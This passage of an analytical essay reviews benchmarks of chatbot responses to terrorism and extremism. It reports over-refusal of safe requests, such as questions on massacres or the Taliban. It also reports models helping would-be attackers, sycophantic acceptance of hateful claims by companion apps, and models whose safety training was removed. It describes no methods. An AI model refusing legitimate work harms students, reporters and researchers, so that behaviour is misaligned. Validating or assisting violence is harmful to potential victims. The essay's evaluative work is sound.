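*XGUARD* improved on simply counting extremist responses by grading severity from 0 to 4. It treats levels 0 to 2, which include sympathy for extremist views, as generally protected speech. Of the six small open-weight models tested, Gemma produced extremist content for 97% of prompts and Llama 3 for 3%. But many of Gemma's responses were at levels 2 and 3, so the 97% probably includes text that is lawful by the paper's own standard.

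The low figure for Llama 3 also calls for caution because Llama 3 did most of the grading. It may have graded its own style of writing more leniently, although its frequent refusals would have kept its score low under almost any grader. Another problem is that level 0 covers both refusals and harmless discussion, so a model that refused every question about extremism would get a perfect score.

Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with web searches handles vague answers better than either earlier test. But graders still have to judge how far an answer goes beyond the search results, and the benchmark's announcement doesn't say who the graders were or how often they agreed. Trained annotators have disagreed considerably about what counts as a call to violence, and judging practical help also requires technical knowledge.

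### Which models the average represents

The average gives a small open-weight model the same weight as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so it is a poor estimate of what a typical user would receive. The 27 models also included two from which other people had removed the safety training, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

If every model received the same number of requests, excluding the two altered models would raise the rate of full refusals from 57% to about 61%. Compliance with requests that stated a harmful purpose would change more, falling from 17% for all 27 models together to about 11% for the other 25. The two altered models would account for about seven percentage points of the 17%. The lower rate is still a serious failure, since these users had said they wanted to cause harm.

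Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, but these rankings are less certain than the averages. With about 90 responses per model, a model that helped a third of the time could easily score ten percentage points higher or lower by chance. A weak model can also look safe because it tries to help and fails, which could be detected by scoring willingness and usefulness separately.

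Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest in the result. It funded the benchmark and offers to help developers build its taxonomy into their testing, so alarming findings could create demand for its expertise. Few other organisations know as much about terrorists' use of technology, and most specialists who could build such a test would have the same interest. Independent graders could check a sample of the responses without making dangerous answers public.

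### When the user claims to be a researcher

Models complied with 42% of requests when the user claimed to be a researcher, compared with 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose for the same technical content. Tech Against Terrorism treats this difference as a weakness. It clearly is one for weapon instructions, which are dangerous whatever the user's purpose.

For other requests, the higher rate is harder to interpret. A researcher may need to know how a group vets its recruits, and a model that ignored the stated purpose would have to either refuse the researcher or help someone who had announced a plan to join. The benchmark treats every request as harmful, so it counts compliance as a failure in both cases. It can't show whether models generally comply too readily with people who say they are researchers, because it includes no requests that a truthful researcher ought to be able to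 make.

A fairer test would divide the requests by how useful the answers would be to an attacker. Models should refuse to give detailed attack instructions for any of the three stated purposes. Their answers to questions about a group's history or recruitment could reasonably depend on the purpose, but should still leave out anything a recruiter could use directly.

### Does help beyond a web search matter?

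Some terrorism researchers doubt that such help changes much. GNET reviewed public cases and found none in which generative AI provided capabilities that would have been hard to get by other means. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI but doesn't expect AI to make attacks more frequent or more successful. Would-be attackers can already find information about bombs and 3D-printed guns online.

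Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information. He argues that chatbots make the search faster, easier and more complete, so people who lacked the time or ability can get further. He worries more about conversation, and contrasts finding a bomb-making manual with having a "bomb-making coach".

The two sides disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. An established group with experienced bomb-makers may gain little from a clear summary of public information, but a teenager who would have given up after an evening of confusing searches could gain much more. The pilot compares the models' answers with a competent person's searches, so it probably understates the benefit to someone who searches badly. It also can't show whether that person could carry out the instructions.

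The pilot also did not test coaching, because it used only single questions. A model could refuse every request for instructions and still encourage an attacker over several weeks. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. She thinks it can speed up a person's path to violence by validating grievances before any planning begins. Researchers need to use longer conversations to test whether it does.

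### Longer conversations

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots whose prompts included signs of the user's motives, such as racist or misogynist language. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, eight of the ten helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

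Gizmodo reports that Claude refused to give practical help in 49 of 72 cases. In one, it declined to answer an ordinary shopping question because the user's earlier messages suggested an attack on a school. A grader who saw only the last question might call that over-refusal. The other chatbots' high rates of help probably also depended on questions that looked innocent in isolation. Meta and Microsoft said they had since made fixes.

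*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for ISD, measured how chatbots respond to a user's beliefs. It included general chatbots, companion apps and Arya, a chatbot from the far-right social network Gab. Two analysts held separate conversations with each chatbot about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, playing users who ranged from curious to ready to act. They graded 1,800 responses.

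About half of the chatbots' responses challenged the user's harmful claims directly, often with advice or sources of support. Another 19% accepted the claims uncritically, and 9% actively encouraged them, mostly from Arya. Among the other nine chatbots, about one response in 30 was high-risk. The chatbots declined to continue in only about 2% of responses, so counting only refusals as safe would have made them appear almost uniformly unsafe.

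The average risk score for those nine chatbots rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations continued. Their responses didn't become consistently more protective when the user moved from curiosity towards action. Two companion apps, Nomi and Replika, accepted the user's claims uncritically in more than 40% of responses. This somewhat supports Klein's concern about validation, although the users were analysts and nobody measured whether a chatbot changed a real person's views.

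Long conversations are harder to compare than single questions. The analysts began with the same messages but then adapted their questions to each chatbot's answers, so some differences between the chatbots' results may have come from the questions. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe a benchmark in development that would use simulated users instead. Experts who work with people leaving violent extremism will check whether the conversations are realistic and whether AI grading matches human grading.

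### Refusing legitimate requests

All these tests mainly measure harmful answers. A developer that used them alone could improve its scores by making its model refuse more requests, including legitimate ones from students and reporters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how a model with stronger safety training may also refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A common example is a programmer's question about how to "kill" a computer process.

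*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 340 safe prompts with alarming wording and 240 unsafe ones. The table shows how often two of the models refused, including partial refusals of safe prompts.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 81% | 91% |
| Safe prompts refused | 4% | 27% |

Qwen2-VL would rank first on a benchmark containing only unsafe prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 would rank first on one containing only safe prompts. If 1,000 people asked questions of this kind and ten of them intended harm, Qwen2-VL would, at these rates, refuse about one more of the ten than DeepSeek-R1, but also about 230 more of the other 990. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the one extra answer would have been, and a single refusal rate shows neither this tradeoff nor the danger.

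The 27% figure comes from the study's results by prompt type. The study's text gives 57% for the same model, but the individual results fit the lower figure. Either way, the prompts were chosen to look dangerous, so the model would refuse ordinary questions less often.

Qwen2-VL refused 48% of safe questions about historical events, such as massacres, and DeepSeek-Coder refused 20%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 refused none. These percentages are imprecise because the category had only 25 questions, but the difference between 12 refusals and none is large. In another example, a model declined to explain the history of the Taliban. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

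The study's 12 types of prompt do not include journalism or work to prevent extremism. Reporters and youth workers are likely to have more trouble than historians because they often need to handle propaganda directly, so a model's score on safe questions about past massacres is weak evidence of how it would treat their requests.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) uses a model to generate harmless questions on sensitive subjects, drawing on Wikipedia articles and earlier benchmarks. Its instructions call for short, natural questions that don't mention a thesis or research project, since real users seldom give such explanations. A terrorism benchmark could use this method to pair each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same subject, then report how often models answer the harmful requests and how often they refuse the legitimate ones. Youth workers and reporters would need to check the legitimate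 requests, because a model may not know what their jobs involve.

### Uneven treatment

The ISD study gives the most direct comparison between ideologies. This table excludes Arya.

| Response to the user | Antisemitism | Hatred of migrants | Misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged harmful claims directly | 61% | 56% | 49% |
| Offered other views without taking a firm position | 7% | 16% | 21% |
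| Accepted the claims uncritically | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The chatbots were firmest against antisemitism and most likely to present misogyny as having several sides. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards against antisemitism are somewhat stronger. But the conversations necessarily differed, and a complaint about migration may include a policy question on which a chatbot should present several views. The nearly identical rates of uncritical acceptance also suggest that much of the problem is a general tendency to agree with users, which a rule about one ideology wouldn't fix. Arya, by contrast, encouraged or escalated antisemitic claims in 93% of responses and misogynist ones in 58%.

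ISD did not include jihadism. *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?*, a study from Singapore, put neutral questions to 13 general AI systems and five designed for Muslim users. It also questioned a chatbot persona modelled on Sayyid Qutb, an Islamist thinker whose writings influenced jihadists. All of them rejected jihadism and attacks on civilians. They differed more over Islamism, the view that Islamic principles should govern politics. General systems treated it cautiously as a contested subject, while one system for Muslim users called an Islamic state a religious obligation but said that violence was not necessary to achieve one.

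This is reassuring about simple questions, but the agreement on jihadism arises partly because the study took its definitions from the AI systems' own answers, which defined jihadism as an ideology that legitimises violence. The study also included no matching questions about Christian or Hindu nationalism, so it can't show whether models treat Islam more harshly or more leniently than other religions.

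The largest remaining gap in these tests is how models respond in different languages. The West Point study, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark and the Singapore study all used only English. A classifier trained mostly on English may miss threats in Urdu, and a model whose training data contains Arabic religious terms mainly in reports about terrorism may refuse an innocent question about them. An overall score could hide both errors if they cancelled out. To detect them, testers would need native speakers to write harmful and legitimate requests in each language, because translated English prompts would miss local slang and the ordinary meanings of words such as *shaheed*.
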